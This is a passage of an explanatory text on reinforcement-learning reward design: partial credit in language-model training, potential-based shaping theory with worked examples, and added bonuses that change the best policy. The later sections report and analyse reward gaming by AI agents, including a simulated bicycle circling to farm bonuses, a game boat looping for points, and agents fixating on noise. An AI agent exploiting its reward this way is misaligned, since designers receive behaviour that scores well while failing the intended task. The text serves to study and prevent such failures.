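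Sun and colleagues obtained a similar result with Manufactoria. They trained the model on three basic puzzle families, then on one of two intermediate families of similar difficulty, and finally on HAS. After training on REGEX, which asks for programs that recognise repeated colour patterns, the model mastered HAS almost completely. After training on COMPR, which treats the colours as binary digits and asks whether the number is at least, say, 27, the model's success on HAS stayed low.

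Huang and colleagues' study of multiplication showed that gaps in difficulty can block progress. These two experiments show that an easy task must also give practice in a method the hard task needs. Such tasks do not always exist, so Sun and colleagues regard partial credit, which requires no extra family of problems, as more widely usable. The model must also be able to solve the easier tasks sometimes, or they too will earn only zero reward.

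### How a mediocre answer can trap a policy

Partial credit can slow learning even when it is lower than the reward for full success. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, proved this for a policy that chooses among one best output, one mediocre output and a set of bad ones. In the simplest version the policy is tabular, so training on one output leaves the logits of the others alone. The logit of output y then rises at the rate

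π(y) · (r(y) − V)

where π(y) is the output's current probability, r(y) is its reward and V is the policy's average reward. A common output with a modest advantage can therefore gain faster than a rare output with a large one.

Suppose the best output has reward 1 and probability 5%, the mediocre one has reward 0.8 and probability 50%, and the bad ones have reward −1 and share the remaining 45%. The average reward is 0.05 + 0.40 − 0.45 = 0. The best output's logit rises at a rate of 0.05 × 1 = 0.05. The mediocre output's logit rises eight times as fast, at 0.50 × 0.8 = 0.40.

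Because the probabilities must add up to 1, the best output can lose probability as the mediocre one gains it. If there are very many bad outputs, each with a tiny probability, the best output falls from 5% to about 2% after five units of time and to about 1% after ten. By then the mediocre output has passed 90%. Even if all the bad outputs were removed at that point, the best one would need about 270 more units to rise from 1% to 50%, because its reward is only 0.2 higher than the mediocre one's. If the mediocre output had scored −1 from the start, the best output would have reached 50% in under 13 units.

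This trap cannot be detected from the reward variance at the start of training, which is 0.82 with credit for the mediocre output and 0.19 without it. This is consistent with Razin and colleagues' theorem, which gives only a minimum learning time. The variance collapses later, as the policy concentrates on the mediocre output.

For the general result, let x₀ be the initial probability of the best output. Shang and colleagues prove that the time needed to get close to the maximum reward is

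- at least C₁ · x₀^(−14/13) with credit for the mediocre output
- at most C₂ · x₀^(−1) when the mediocre output scores as low as the bad ones

where C₁ and C₂ depend on the rewards and on how close to the maximum the policy has to get. As x₀ approaches zero, the difference between the two times grows without limit.

In the proof, the best output keeps losing probability until the total probability of all outputs other than the mediocre one is of the order of x₀^(14/13). A policy that nearly always gives the same output has almost no gradient, so the time it needs to leave the trap is at least of the order of x₀^(−14/13).

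The guaranteed delay can become arbitrarily long, but it grows very slowly as x₀ shrinks. The two exponents differ by only 1/13, so x₀ has to shrink by a factor of ten trillion before the guaranteed ratio between the times grows tenfold. The actual delay may be much longer than this minimum. The full theorem also assumes a rather extreme starting point. With a mediocre reward of 0.8, the policy must already give the mediocre output more than 90% of the time. However, the simulations by Shang and colleagues show the same stalling when the policy starts at 5% for the best output and 50% for the mediocre one. Like the variance theorem, the proof assumes exact gradients, and it covers a single prompt.

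Shang and colleagues prove that shared features between outputs can remove the trap or make it permanent. If raising the probability of the mediocre output also raises that of the best one, credit for the mediocre output need not delay learning. If the two are similar enough, withholding that credit can even keep the policy from ever reaching the best output, because lowering the probability of the mediocre output also lowers that of the best one. If raising the probability of the mediocre output lowers that of the best one, the delay gets longer, and from some starting points the policy never escapes.

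### Two writing constraints

Shang and colleagues then tested whether the trap occurs in a real language model. They added two instructions to each ordinary prompt, such as starting the response with a verb, and used the same two throughout a dataset. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO under two reward schemes. Partial credit gave 0.5 for each instruction satisfied, while pass/fail gave 1 for satisfying both and 0 otherwise.

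When the untrained model satisfied one constraint much more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, while pass/fail reward taught it both. Both schemes tended to work well when the model initially satisfied the two constraints about equally often.

To see how the schemes differ, suppose that in a group of eight responses, one satisfies both constraints, five satisfy only the easy one, and two satisfy neither.

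| Response satisfies | Number in group | Advantage with partial credit | Advantage with pass/fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| both constraints | 1 | 1.88 | 2.65 |
| only the easy one | 5 | 0.21 | −0.38 |
| neither | 2 | −1.46 | −0.38 |

Partial credit makes the five half-right responses more likely, whereas pass/fail reward makes them less likely. In a group with no fully correct response, partial credit still makes the half-right ones more likely, while pass/fail reward gives every response the same score, so there is no update. If full successes are rare, most of the training signal under partial credit therefore rewards meeting the easy constraint.

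Once every response satisfies the easy constraint, the two schemes become identical under GRPO. Rewards of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 give the same advantages as 1, 0, 0 and 0, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference in scale. Any harm must therefore come earlier, when the model may settle into ways of meeting the easy constraint that almost never meet the hard one.

Shang and colleagues also report exceptions, where the model started out much better at one constraint and still learned both quickly with partial credit, even though pass/fail training failed. A large gap between the starting rates is therefore a warning sign, but it isn't enough on its own to predict whether partial credit will work.

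### When half-right answers lead to right ones

The formula for the logits shows when partial credit is risky. Let m be the probability of a half-right output, x that of a fully right one, and c the credit for being half right, with full success worth 1. If training on one output has no effect on the other, the half-right output gains faster whenever

m · (c − V) > x · (1 − V)

For example, if m is 0.6, x is 0.01, c is 0.5 and everything else scores 0, then V is 0.31. The left side is 0.114 and the right side is 0.007, so the half-right output gains about sixteen times as fast.

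The formula also implies that partial credit has little effect if a half-right output is very rare at the start, because m is then tiny. If the credit c is below the current average V, training makes the half-right output less likely. A fixed credit can therefore make that output more likely early in training and less likely later, although in a trap V may never rise far enough above c for this to help.

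In Manufactoria, x was close to zero and programs that passed some tests were common enough to raise the score, so the formula predicts that the model would get stuck. It did when the partial credit was permanent. It escaped under the staged scheme because the warm-up had made complete solutions slightly more likely, which can only happen if partly working programs have something in common with complete ones. The pass/fail reward that followed no longer favoured the partly working programs, but without the warm-up there would have been no complete solutions for it to reinforce.

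| Task | Full success at the start | Added help | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufactoria, HAS | none in 128 attempts | permanent credit for tests passed | under 0.01% full passes |
| Manufactoria, HAS | none in 128 attempts | the same credit, later withdrawn | nearly 100% |
| Manufactoria, PREPEND | none | credit for tests passed | no full passes |
| Large star graphs | none | step scores based on eventual success | no correct routes |
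| Large star graphs | none | medium-sized graphs in the training data | about 85% |
| Two constraints, unequal at the start | possible but rare | permanent credit for each constraint | sometimes only the easier one learned |
| Two constraints, similar at the start | possible | permanent credit for each constraint | both usually learned |

These experiments used different models and tasks, so the table cannot show how much each factor matters. It does suggest tracking the rate of full success during a warm-up as well as the partial score. In HAS, a small rise in full successes was enough for pass/fail reward to take over. In PREPEND, the partial score rose while full success remained at zero, so pass/fail reward would have had no successes to reinforce. If the model already succeeds sometimes, pass/fail reward may work from the start, and partial credit is worth adding only if its benefit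 outweighs the risk of a trap. Shang and colleagues suggest that future schemes could adjust the credit for each prompt and stage of training.

### Denser rewards can make a task harder

A task with denser rewards is not always easier, although designers often describe difficult tasks as having sparse rewards. *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (Molinghen and Lenaerts, 2025) gives a counterexample in a small maze, defining reward density as the share of possible moves that earn a reward. At first, 3 of the maze's 101 possible moves led to the exit and earned a reward, a density of 2.97%. Blocking up to four unrewarded moves raised the density to as much as 3 in 97, or 3.09%, but an agent moving at random for 200,000 steps reached the exit less often as the density rose.

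The agent in this experiment did not learn. The researchers raised the density by closing off routes, without adding any reward. The result shows that density is a poor measure of difficulty, but it does not show that extra rewards are harmful.

Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022) found in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* that adding rewards for subgoals could slow learning. Their agent had to walk along a chain of 60 states to reach a goal. In the basic version, it received 1 at the goal and −1 everywhere else. When every third state became a subgoal with a reward of −0.7 instead of −1, the agent learned more slowly. When the subgoal rewards instead rose towards the goal, it learned considerably faster. All three versions had the same best policy, so they differed only in how easy that policy was to find. With equal subgoal rewards, the agent has to look far ahead to find a reason to leave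 one subgoal for the next, whereas with rising rewards the next subgoal is visibly better.

The timing of a reward matters as well. Molinghen and Lenaerts studied a grid game in which agents must get past coloured lasers to reach the exits, but earn nothing for getting past them. An agent can block a laser of its own colour to let others pass, but a laser of another colour kills it. Two methods designed to find useful subgoals automatically, MASER and HAVEN, did no better than a simpler method. Molinghen and Lenaerts suspect that both can recognise a subgoal only if it earns a reward. MASER, for instance, picks subgoals by their expected return, which carries little information when the team never finishes. This is much like the step scores in the graph task.

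On a smaller map with two lasers, Molinghen and Lenaerts rewarded the team the first time each agent crossed each laser. They used potential-based shaping to keep these rewards from changing which policy was best. Across 30 training runs, the agents learned a good policy much faster than without the rewards. When the researchers delayed the rewards by one to four steps, keeping their number the same, the agents did worse as the delay grew.

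## Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Potential-based shaping, which Molinghen and Lenaerts used in their laser game, gives every state a score and rewards the learner for changes in that score. This shifts every policy's expected return by the same amount, so it can't alter which policy is best, but it also can't give a flat objective a slope. When it speeds up learning, it does so by improving the learner's early estimates.

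### The theorem and its proof

The designer chooses a potential Φ(s), a number for each state that is higher where the prospects look better. A move from state s to state s′ then earns the added reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that R + F has the same optimal policies as R alone, even if Φ is misleading. The weight λ does not change this, because λF is the shaping reward for the potential λΦ.

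To prove it, add up the discounted shaping rewards along a walk through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T:

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last appears twice with opposite signs and cancels. If the walk goes on forever, γ^T shrinks to zero and takes the first term with it, as long as γ is below 1 and the potentials stay within fixed limits. If the walk ends, the designer can remove that term by setting the potential of the final state to zero. Only −Φ(s₀) is left, and no policy controls where the walk starts. The expected return J of every policy π therefore shifts by the same constant:

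J′(π) = J(π) − E[Φ(s₀)]

The shift preserves the order of all policies, from the best to the worst, which is more than the theorem promises.

### A corridor with five states

Take a corridor of five states with the goal at one end, and let the walker start at the other end, four steps away. Entering the goal pays 1 and ends the walk. Let γ = 0.9 and let Φ be minus the distance to the goal, so the potentials run −4, −3, −2, −1, 0. The shaping rewards are then:

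| Move | At distance 4 | At distance 3 | At distance 2 | At distance 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one step towards the goal | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| one step away from the goal | 0.4 (she hits the wall and stays put) | −0.6 | −0.7 | −0.8 |

For instance, the first step towards the goal gives a shaping reward of 0.9 × (−3) − (−4) = 1.3, and the step back gives 0.9 × (−4) − (−3) = −0.6. Going forward and back therefore gives 1.3 − 0.6 = 0.7, or 0.76 after discounting the second step, which seems to encourage the agent to go round in circles. According to Bahrpeyma's *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a simulated cyclist that circled to collect progress rewards motivated the theorem.

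Here, however, looping gains her nothing:

| Behaviour | Shaping reward | Main reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| walks straight to the goal | 4.000 | 0.729 | 4.729 |
| makes one loop, then walks to the goal | 4.000 | 0.590 | 4.590 |
| loops forever | 4.000 | 0 | 4.000 |
| walks into the wall forever | 4.000 | 0 | 4.000 |

Each loop adds 0.76 in shaping rewards but delays everything after it by two steps. The walk from the start to the goal is worth 4.0 in shaping rewards, and a two-step delay reduces that to 0.81 × 4.0 = 3.24, a loss of 0.76. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give the intuition for the undiscounted case, where the shaping rewards around any cycle add up to zero. With discounting, the sum can be positive, and the guarantee is only that no policy gains by repeating the cycle.

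### How the end of an episode can break the guarantee

The proof requires the leftover term γ^T Φ(s_T) to be zero. Suppose the designer subtracts 2 from every potential in the corridor, including the goal's. An agent that loops forever now collects 6 in shaping rewards. An agent that walks straight to the goal collects 6 − 0.656 × 2 = 4.69, plus 0.73 from the main reward, for a total of 5.42, so the best policy is now to avoid the goal. Resetting the goal's potential to zero fixes this, because the last step then gives a shaping reward of 3 instead of 1.2 and the direct route's shaping total returns to 6.

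Time limits cause the same problem. With the original potentials and a cut-off after ten steps, a walker who ends back at distance 4 collects 2.61 in shaping rewards, while one who ends at distance 1 collects 3.65. Neither has reached the goal, but the second now ranks higher. Müller and Kudenko (2025) point out in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the zero rule must therefore also cover the state in which a time limit ends an episode. This is easy to overlook because that state may be an ordinary one in the middle of the task.

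### Could any other term be as safe?

In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Without further knowledge of the environment, no other kind of added reward is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged, because a term that isn't potential-based must have different totals on two routes from the same starting point. Suppose its total is 0.3 higher on the first route, while the total main reward is 0.1 higher on the second. The second route is better, but R + F is higher on the first.

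This argument works only if the learner can choose between the two routes. The original proof assumed that any state might lead directly to any other. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) showed in *Calculus on MDPs* that a much weaker assumption is enough. Where one state might lead to either of two others, it need only be possible that different actions lead to them. So for a designer who has a street map but doesn't know which streets are closed, shaping based on a potential is still the only kind guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged.

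A designer who fully knows the environment has other options. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) describes reward changes that keep the expected reward of every action the same. If a bus takes the walker to one of two stops with equal probability, the designer can add 1 for arriving at the first stop and subtract 1 for arriving at the second without changing the value of boarding. If the probabilities change, the two adjustments no longer cancel out on average and the value of boarding changes, whereas shaping with a potential leaves the best policy unchanged whatever the probabilities are.

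### A flat objective stays flat

Policy gradient methods follow the slope of J, and adding a constant to a function doesn't change its slope. Therefore

∇J′(π) = ∇J(π)

Both are close to zero on a plateau. With exact gradients, the policy with one adjustable number would still need about 108 units of time to go from 1% to 50% success under any potential-based shaping. Shaping shifts the reward of every response to a given prompt by the same amount, so the reward variance stays the same and Razin and colleagues' bounds don't loosen.

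The shaping rewards cancel in GRPO when it compares whole responses. If γ = 1 and the finished response has a potential of zero, the shaping rewards over a response add up to −Φ(prompt), whatever the response contains. With Φ(prompt) = 0.3, a group's rewards of 1, 0, 0, 0 become 0.7, −0.3, −0.3, −0.3. The mean also falls by 0.3, so the advantages stay at 1.73 and −0.58. If all four responses are wrong, each scores −0.3, so they are still tied.

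Partial credit behaves differently because it breaks the rule that the potential must be zero in final states. In Manufactoria, the share of tests passed was a property of the finished program. Used as a potential, it would have to be set to zero for every finished program, and the credit would disappear. Sun and colleagues' warm-up worked because the credit stayed in the total reward, much like the corridor walker's leftover reward for ending close to the goal.

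Partial credit can also leave the best output unchanged, since full success still scores highest. But it changes the ranking of the failures, which potential-based shaping can't do. A learner on a plateau needs a signal that favors some failures over others, and any term that provides this by changing the objective loses part of potential-based shaping's guarantee. The learner may then settle on a mediocre output even though the best one is unchanged, as in Shang and colleagues' trap.

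### A head start for value estimates

None of this prevents shaping from helping learners that rely on their own unfinished estimates. *Q-learning*, a standard method of this kind, stores an estimate Q(s, a) for each action in each state, usually picks the action with the highest estimate, and updates it after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · (r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

Here r is the reward just received, α is the learning rate, and the maximum runs over the actions available in the next state. The learner updates without waiting for the walk to end, using its current estimate for the next state in place of the rest of the return. This is called *bootstrapping*.

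Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared two such learners. The first starts with a table Q₀ and receives shaping rewards. The second starts with Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s) and receives no shaping rewards. In the corridor with Q₀ = 0, the first learner's error on stepping from distance 4 to distance 3 is 1.3 + 0 − 0 = 1.3. The second learner's error is 0 + 0.9 × (−3) − (−4), which is also 1.3. Wiewiora proved by induction that the two learners make identical updates as long as they have the same experiences. Their estimates then always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. They therefore choose actions in the same way if their choices depend only on the differences between the estimates for each action. This is true of most common rules, such as always taking the action with the highest estimate, or doing so except for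 occasional random actions.

Shaping thus has the same effect as setting the agent's initial guesses. When the states fit in a table, Wiewiora suggests writing the guesses into the table. A neural network has no such table, so adding a reward is often easier.

The corridor also shows why shaping helps only temporarily. Consider a policy gradient method that estimates the advantage of a step as r + F + γV(s′) − V(s), where V is a learned value function that starts at zero. Before the walker has ever found the goal, a step forward from distance 4 has an estimated advantage of 1.3, and the step back to 4 has −0.6. Without shaping, both would be zero. If the walker keeps failing, V gradually approaches −Φ, the value of the shaping rewards alone. The estimated advantage is then 1.3 + 0.9 × 3 − 4 = 0 for the step forward and −0.6 + 0.9 × 4 − 3 = 0 for the step back, so shaping no longer favors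 either step. Before that happens, shaping may have led the walker to the goal, which would give the main reward something to reinforce, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

### Choosing a potential

Since every potential is equally safe, the choice is entirely about speed. Müller and Kudenko ask what a Q-learner makes of its first visit to a state, when every estimate still equals the same initial value Q₀. The estimate for an action goes up if

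r + F > (1 − γ)Q₀

and down if the left side is smaller. A good potential should raise the estimates for steps that make progress and lower them for steps back. Standing still shouldn't look attractive.

With Q₀ = 0, the corridor's potential fails the last test. Walking into the wall gives a reward of 0.4, so a learner that tries it first will prefer it to any untried action. Adding 4 to the potential of every state except the goal fixes this by reducing that reward to 0. But the last step before the goal then gives −3 in shaping and 1 in main reward, a total of −2, which at first discourages the learner from reaching the goal. Dividing these new potentials by 4 solves both problems: steps forward give between 0.175 and 0.225, the final step gives 0.25 including the main reward, and steps back give −0.25 or less. All three versions have the same best policy.

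Müller and Kudenko tested shifts of this kind on a grid where the agent earned 1 for reaching the opposite corner and nothing elsewhere. They tried initial estimates of −1, 0 and 1, each with several shifts of the potential. The agent learned the best policy within 250,000 training steps only when the shift matched the initial estimate. The other shifts failed even though the potential was based on the true distance to the goal.

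A second version of the grid gave the agent a reward of −1 for each step. With γ = 0.95 and initial estimates of 0, the matching shift lowers every non-terminal potential by 20. The final potential must be zero, so the agent receives an extra reward of 20 on the step that ends an episode, even if it has only run out of time. In some runs the agent learned the task very quickly, but in others it kept returning to a state where a time limit had once cut it off. The theorem would still rule out that behaviour as optimal over unlimited training, but these runs had a fixed amount of training.

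The researchers saw similar effects with neural networks. In Mountain Car, an underpowered car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley and loses 1 point per step. They used the car's speed as the potential, even though the car must slow down whenever it changes direction. Only two of the shifts they tried solved the task reliably across ten runs, and the one that cancelled the step penalty produced the best policies. In Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole, the exact shift mattered less, but every shift in the wrong direction kept performance close to zero.

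In large environments, potentials based on distance to the goal can also penalise steps towards it. When potentials are positive, the shaping reward for a step forward is positive only if the step raises the potential by more than (1 − γ)/γ times its current value. On a 25-by-25 grid with γ = 0.95 and potentials scaled from 0 to 1, each step forward adds 1/48, or about 0.021. This is too little once the potential exceeds about 0.4, so steps towards the goal then receive negative shaping rewards. Müller and Kudenko avoid this by using 32^Φ as the potential in their experiments. With matching initial estimates, any increase in Φ above 0.015 then receives a positive reward, wherever the agent is.

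Good guidance can be hard to find outside such toy tasks. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of robot locomotion, cites earlier work in which a simulated two-legged robot learned faster with a potential built from reference movements, but the gain depended strongly on the quality of those movements.

### Less noise and shorter horizons

Shaping can also make policy gradients less noisy. It changes the return from state s onwards by −Φ(s), which doesn't depend on the action taken there, so the shift averages out of the gradient as a baseline does. For example, a state might have two equally likely actions that lead to returns of 11 and 10. If the policy has one logit, for the first action, a sample contributes either 0.5 × 11 = 5.5 or −0.5 × 10 = −5 to the gradient. The average is 0.25, but each sample differs from it by 5.25. With Φ(s) = 10.5, the returns become 0.5 and −0.5,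 and both samples contribute exactly 0.25. With a badly chosen Φ(s) = −10, the average is still 0.25, but each sample differs from it by 10.25. Methods that already subtract a good baseline gain little from this effect.

Shaping also lets the learner look less far ahead. The ideal potential is V*, the value of each state under the best policy, though a designer who knew V* would not need learning. In the corridor, V* is 0.729 at distance 4, 0.81 at distance 3, 0.9 at distance 2, 1 at distance 1, and 0 at the goal, where the walk ends. With this potential, the reward plus the shaping term is exactly 0 for every step forward, −0.154 for stepping back from distance 3, and −0.073 for walking into the wall. Even a learner that maximizes only the next reward would therefore reach the goal.

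Bahrpeyma describes how Laud and DeJong (2003) turned this idea into a theory. They count the decisions between an action and the first informative reward, and show that when this number is small, learning time depends on the size of a critical region rather than the size of the whole environment.

A rough guess at V* can also help. *Unpacking Reward Shaping* (Gupta, Zhai and colleagues, 2022) modifies UCBVI, an algorithm that adds a bonus to the value of actions it has rarely tried. The modified version takes a guess Ṽ(s) and a factor β such that V*(s) is never more than βṼ(s). It makes the bonuses proportional to Ṽ and caps its value estimates at βṼ(s). If the cap for one part of a maze is 0.2 and the learner has already found a route worth 0.5, it can leave that part unexplored.

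The researchers measure *regret*, the total return the learner loses over T episodes compared with the best policy. With high probability (at least 1 − δ), the regret is at most of the order of

B · log(T/δ) + (UCBVI's regret on the remaining states)

where B depends on the environment and the quality of the guess, and the remaining states are those the guess could not rule out. The second part grows with √T. Between 10,000 and 1,000,000 episodes, √T grows tenfold, but log T grows only by half, so the states that the guess rules out soon cost very little. In a maze where the learner starts in the middle, a good guess can rule out the half without the goal.

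This is strong evidence that prior knowledge can reduce the exploration needed, but weaker evidence for potential-based shaping. The algorithm uses the guess to decide where to explore and never adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward. The theory covers only environments with finitely many states. Gupta and colleagues also note that practitioners rarely use potential-based shaping and mostly design rewards by hand, accepting that these may change the task.

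### Potentials that depend on actions or change over time

Sometimes a designer knows which action is good but not how good a state is. The potential can then depend on the action as well as the state, with F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a). The shaping terms still telescope, but their sum leaves −Φ(s, a), which differs between actions. Suppose two actions have true values of 1.0 and 0.8, and the designer gives the better one a potential of 0.5 and the other 0. Their shaped values are 0.5 and 0.8, so a learner that picks the action with the larger shaped value chooses the worse action. It has to add each action's potential back before comparing them.

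Potentials can also change during training, for instance as the designer learns more about the task. Bahrpeyma credits Devlin and Kudenko (2012) with the proof that the guarantee survives if

F = γΦ_{t+1}(s′) − Φ_t(s)

where each potential is the one in force when the learner is in that state. The terms then still cancel in pairs. Many systems store past steps and train on them again later, which makes this easy to get wrong. If the software updates the potential of s′ in a stored step but keeps the old one for s, the terms no longer cancel. Updating both is sound at any one moment, but the learner then faces a slightly different shaped task after each update.

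### Turning any advice into a potential

Most people would rather say "reward moves to the right" than write down a potential. *Dynamic potential-based advice* (DPBA) tries to convert such advice into potentials automatically. It reverses the sign of the advice reward, learns a second value function Φ(s, a) from the result, and uses the changing estimates as potentials. DPBA originally set Φ to zero at the start, and the argument was that the learner therefore had nothing to add back when choosing actions.

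*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020), co-written by one of DPBA's inventors, showed that this was wrong. When the learner takes action a in state s at time t, the sum of the shaping rewards still to come is −Φ_t(s, a). The learner therefore has to correct for the current potential, and the starting value of zero matters only at the first step.

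What happens once Φ has settled makes the problem plain. A value function learned from the reversed advice satisfies

Φ(s, a) = −(advice) + γΦ(s′, a′)

on average, so γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) is simply the advice. DPBA ends up paying the learner the raw advice, with all the risks of any other added reward.

Behboudian and colleagues confirmed this on a two-by-two grid, with advice that rewarded moves away from the goal. DPBA never settled on the shortest route, even with more random exploration. A corrected version that added Φ_t back found it. With good advice, however, the corrected version learned more slowly than a learner with no advice. Positive advice makes Φ more and more negative, so adding it back subtracts more from a recommended action than the earlier shaping rewards had added.

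Their repair, *policy invariant explicit shaping* (PIES), leaves the reward alone. The learner estimates the main task's values and the advice's values separately, and picks the action with the highest

Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a)

The minus sign undoes the reversal of the advice. The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls to 0 over a set number of episodes, after which the advice no longer affects the learner's choices. PIES found the best route on the small grid even with bad advice. With good advice, it learned faster than the unadvised learner on a 20-by-20 grid and in Cart Pole.

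The researchers tuned the length of this period to suit the advice. On the small grid, they let bad advice fade over 5 episodes and good advice over 50. Someone who doesn't know whether the advice is good can't make that choice in advance, and bad advice that fades slowly could waste much of the training. Still, PIES keeps the advice out of the reward, so the learner has no lasting incentive to follow it for its own sake.

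## Added rewards that change what is best

Most added rewards are not built from a potential, so they can change which policy is best. If reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and γ is 0.9, a bonus of 0.27 for each step towards the goal is enough to give circling nearby a higher return than arriving. Designers still use such bonuses because they give a learner a signal to follow when the main reward is flat. Several methods try to keep this benefit without changing which policy is best, but in one hard video game most of them did worse than the unmodified bonus.

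### A bicycle that rode in circles

*Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"; Randløv, 1998) describes a learner that had to keep a simulated bicycle upright. At each step, it received measurements of the bicycle's lean and handlebar position, then chose how hard to turn the handlebars and how far to shift its weight. The only reward signal was a penalty for falling over. In the first 151 attempts of one run, the longest ride was 7 metres. Learners needed about 500 falls on average before they could stay up for 1,000 seconds.

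A penalty for falling works well in learning to ride a bicycle because a beginner falls constantly, and some falls come later than others. Learning to reach a distant place is much harder. *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) used a goal 1,000 metres away, so the learner had to balance and steer at the same time. A beginner wobbling around the start never reaches that goal. As Behboudian and colleagues retell the case, a seemingly reasonable reward added for guidance led the agent to ride in a loop, collecting the reward repeatedly.

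An agent riding a bicycle can gain reward by going in circles if it gets a bonus for moving towards the goal but no penalty for moving away. Each circle takes the bicycle away from the goal and back, so the agent collects the bonus again on every lap.

The boat that circled for items exploited a similar loop in a game's own score. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts that the boat circled in a lagoon, timing its turns to hit three targets as they reappeared. It caught fire and crashed into other boats, yet scored 20% more on average than human players.

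### When looping pays more than arriving

Take the corridor again, with a goal that pays 1 and ends the walk, and γ = 0.9. Each step towards the goal now pays b, including the last one, and stepping away costs nothing. From one step away, finishing is worth 1 + b. If the walker instead steps back and forth forever, she collects b on every second step:

γb + γ³b + γ⁵b + … = γb / (1 − γ²) = 4.74b

Looping is better when 4.74b exceeds 1 + b, which happens once b is above 0.268.

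| Bonus b | Value of finishing | Value of looping |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 0.47 |
| 0.2 | 1.20 | 0.95 |
| 0.3 | 1.30 | 1.42 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 2.37 |

The threshold is the same when the agent is further from the goal. Above it, the best policy is to walk straight to the last corner before the goal, collecting b at every step, and then turn back. Anyone who tracked only how close the agent got to the goal would think that training had almost succeeded.

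As γ approaches 1, a smaller bonus is enough to make the loop worth more than the goal. The general threshold is (1 − γ²)/(γ + γ² − 1), which falls to about 0.02 at γ = 0.99. With γ = 1 and no time limit, any positive bonus is enough. The threshold also scales with the main reward, so at γ = 0.9 a bonus of 0.134 would be enough if the goal reward were only 0.5. A value of b that is safe on one task may therefore be unsafe on another.

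Penalizing steps away from the goal solves the problem in the corridor. With b = 0.5, a penalty above 0.165 makes finishing better than looping. If the penalty equals b, the loop has a negative value for any positive b, because each penalty comes one step before the bonus that would offset it.

### Bonuses for visiting new places

A novelty bonus discourages simple loops because it shrinks as the learner collects it. In a small environment, the designer can count visits to each state and add a bonus of 1/√N on the Nth visit. The bonus is then 1 on the first visit, 0.1 on the hundredth and 0.01 on the ten-thousandth.

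Suppose the corridor is 50 steps long and the main reward is zero until the end. A walker who chooses directions at random takes 2,550 steps on average to get there, and until then she has no evidence about which direction is better. With the novelty bonus, places near the start soon give very little reward, while the first unvisited place gives 1. Once her value estimates reflect this, she walks to the edge of the known area and takes a step beyond it. The known area grows until it includes the goal, and the main reward then gives her a reason to return there.

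Counting is less useful in video games, where the same screen may rarely appear twice. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists several bonuses designed for such environments, including a count-based method from 2016, a curiosity module from 2017 and random network distillation (RND) from 2018. RND uses two neural networks. The first has fixed random weights and turns each screen into a list of numbers. The second learns to reproduce those numbers by training on the screens the agent visits. Its error is low for familiar screens and high for new ones, so the error serves as the novelty bonus.

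These methods became closely associated with Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player must get through many dangers between rewards. According to Forbes and colleagues, an agent needs such a bonus to find any of the game's rewards consistently.

### When noise looks like novelty

The bonus shrinks only if the agent's observations become familiar. Researchers illustrate this failure with a television that shows random static. A method that rewards prediction errors keeps rewarding the agent for watching, because the next image is always unpredictable. The agent may then stay in front of the screen and neglect the main task.

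A small bonus is enough to cause this. At γ = 0.9, a television that gives a bonus of 0.1 at every step has a value of 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1, the same as a goal one step away that has no bonus. At γ = 0.99, a bonus of only 0.01 per step gives the same value.

In Montezuma's Revenge, agents trained with RND tend to seek out danger, which researchers call "dancing with skulls". Forbes and colleagues describe two attempts to weaken such distractions. One lowers the weight of the bonus when exploration seems unnecessary, and the other rewards only unfamiliar kinds of surprise. Both need additional networks and computation, and neither has a proof that the best policy stays the same.

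Novelty bonuses for language models have a similar problem. If novelty is measured by exact wording, almost every long response counts as new, and random text counts as the newest. Yang and colleagues discuss bonuses for rarely tried lines of reasoning. These bonuses therefore depend on a good measure of how similar two lines of reasoning are.

### Bonuses for acting at random

An entropy bonus rewards the policy for spreading its probability over several actions. In a given state, the entropy is

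H = −Σ π(a|s) · log π(a|s)

It is zero when the policy always chooses the same action, and highest when all actions are equally likely.

In the example with one adjustable number θ, the learner now maximises p + λH instead of p. The slope changes from p(1 − p) to

p(1 − p) · (1 − λθ)

When the policy strongly prefers the wrong output, θ is negative and the bonus makes the slope steeper. At p = 0.01 and λ = 0.5, the slope is 3.3 times as steep as it is without the bonus, which would shorten the plateau.

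The added reward also changes which policy is best. The slope reaches zero at θ = 1/λ, so training stops there even though a higher p would earn more main reward. The best p is 0.99995 for λ = 0.1, 0.88 for λ = 0.5 and 0.73 for λ = 1. With λ = 1, a fully trained policy would still give the wrong output more than a quarter of the time.

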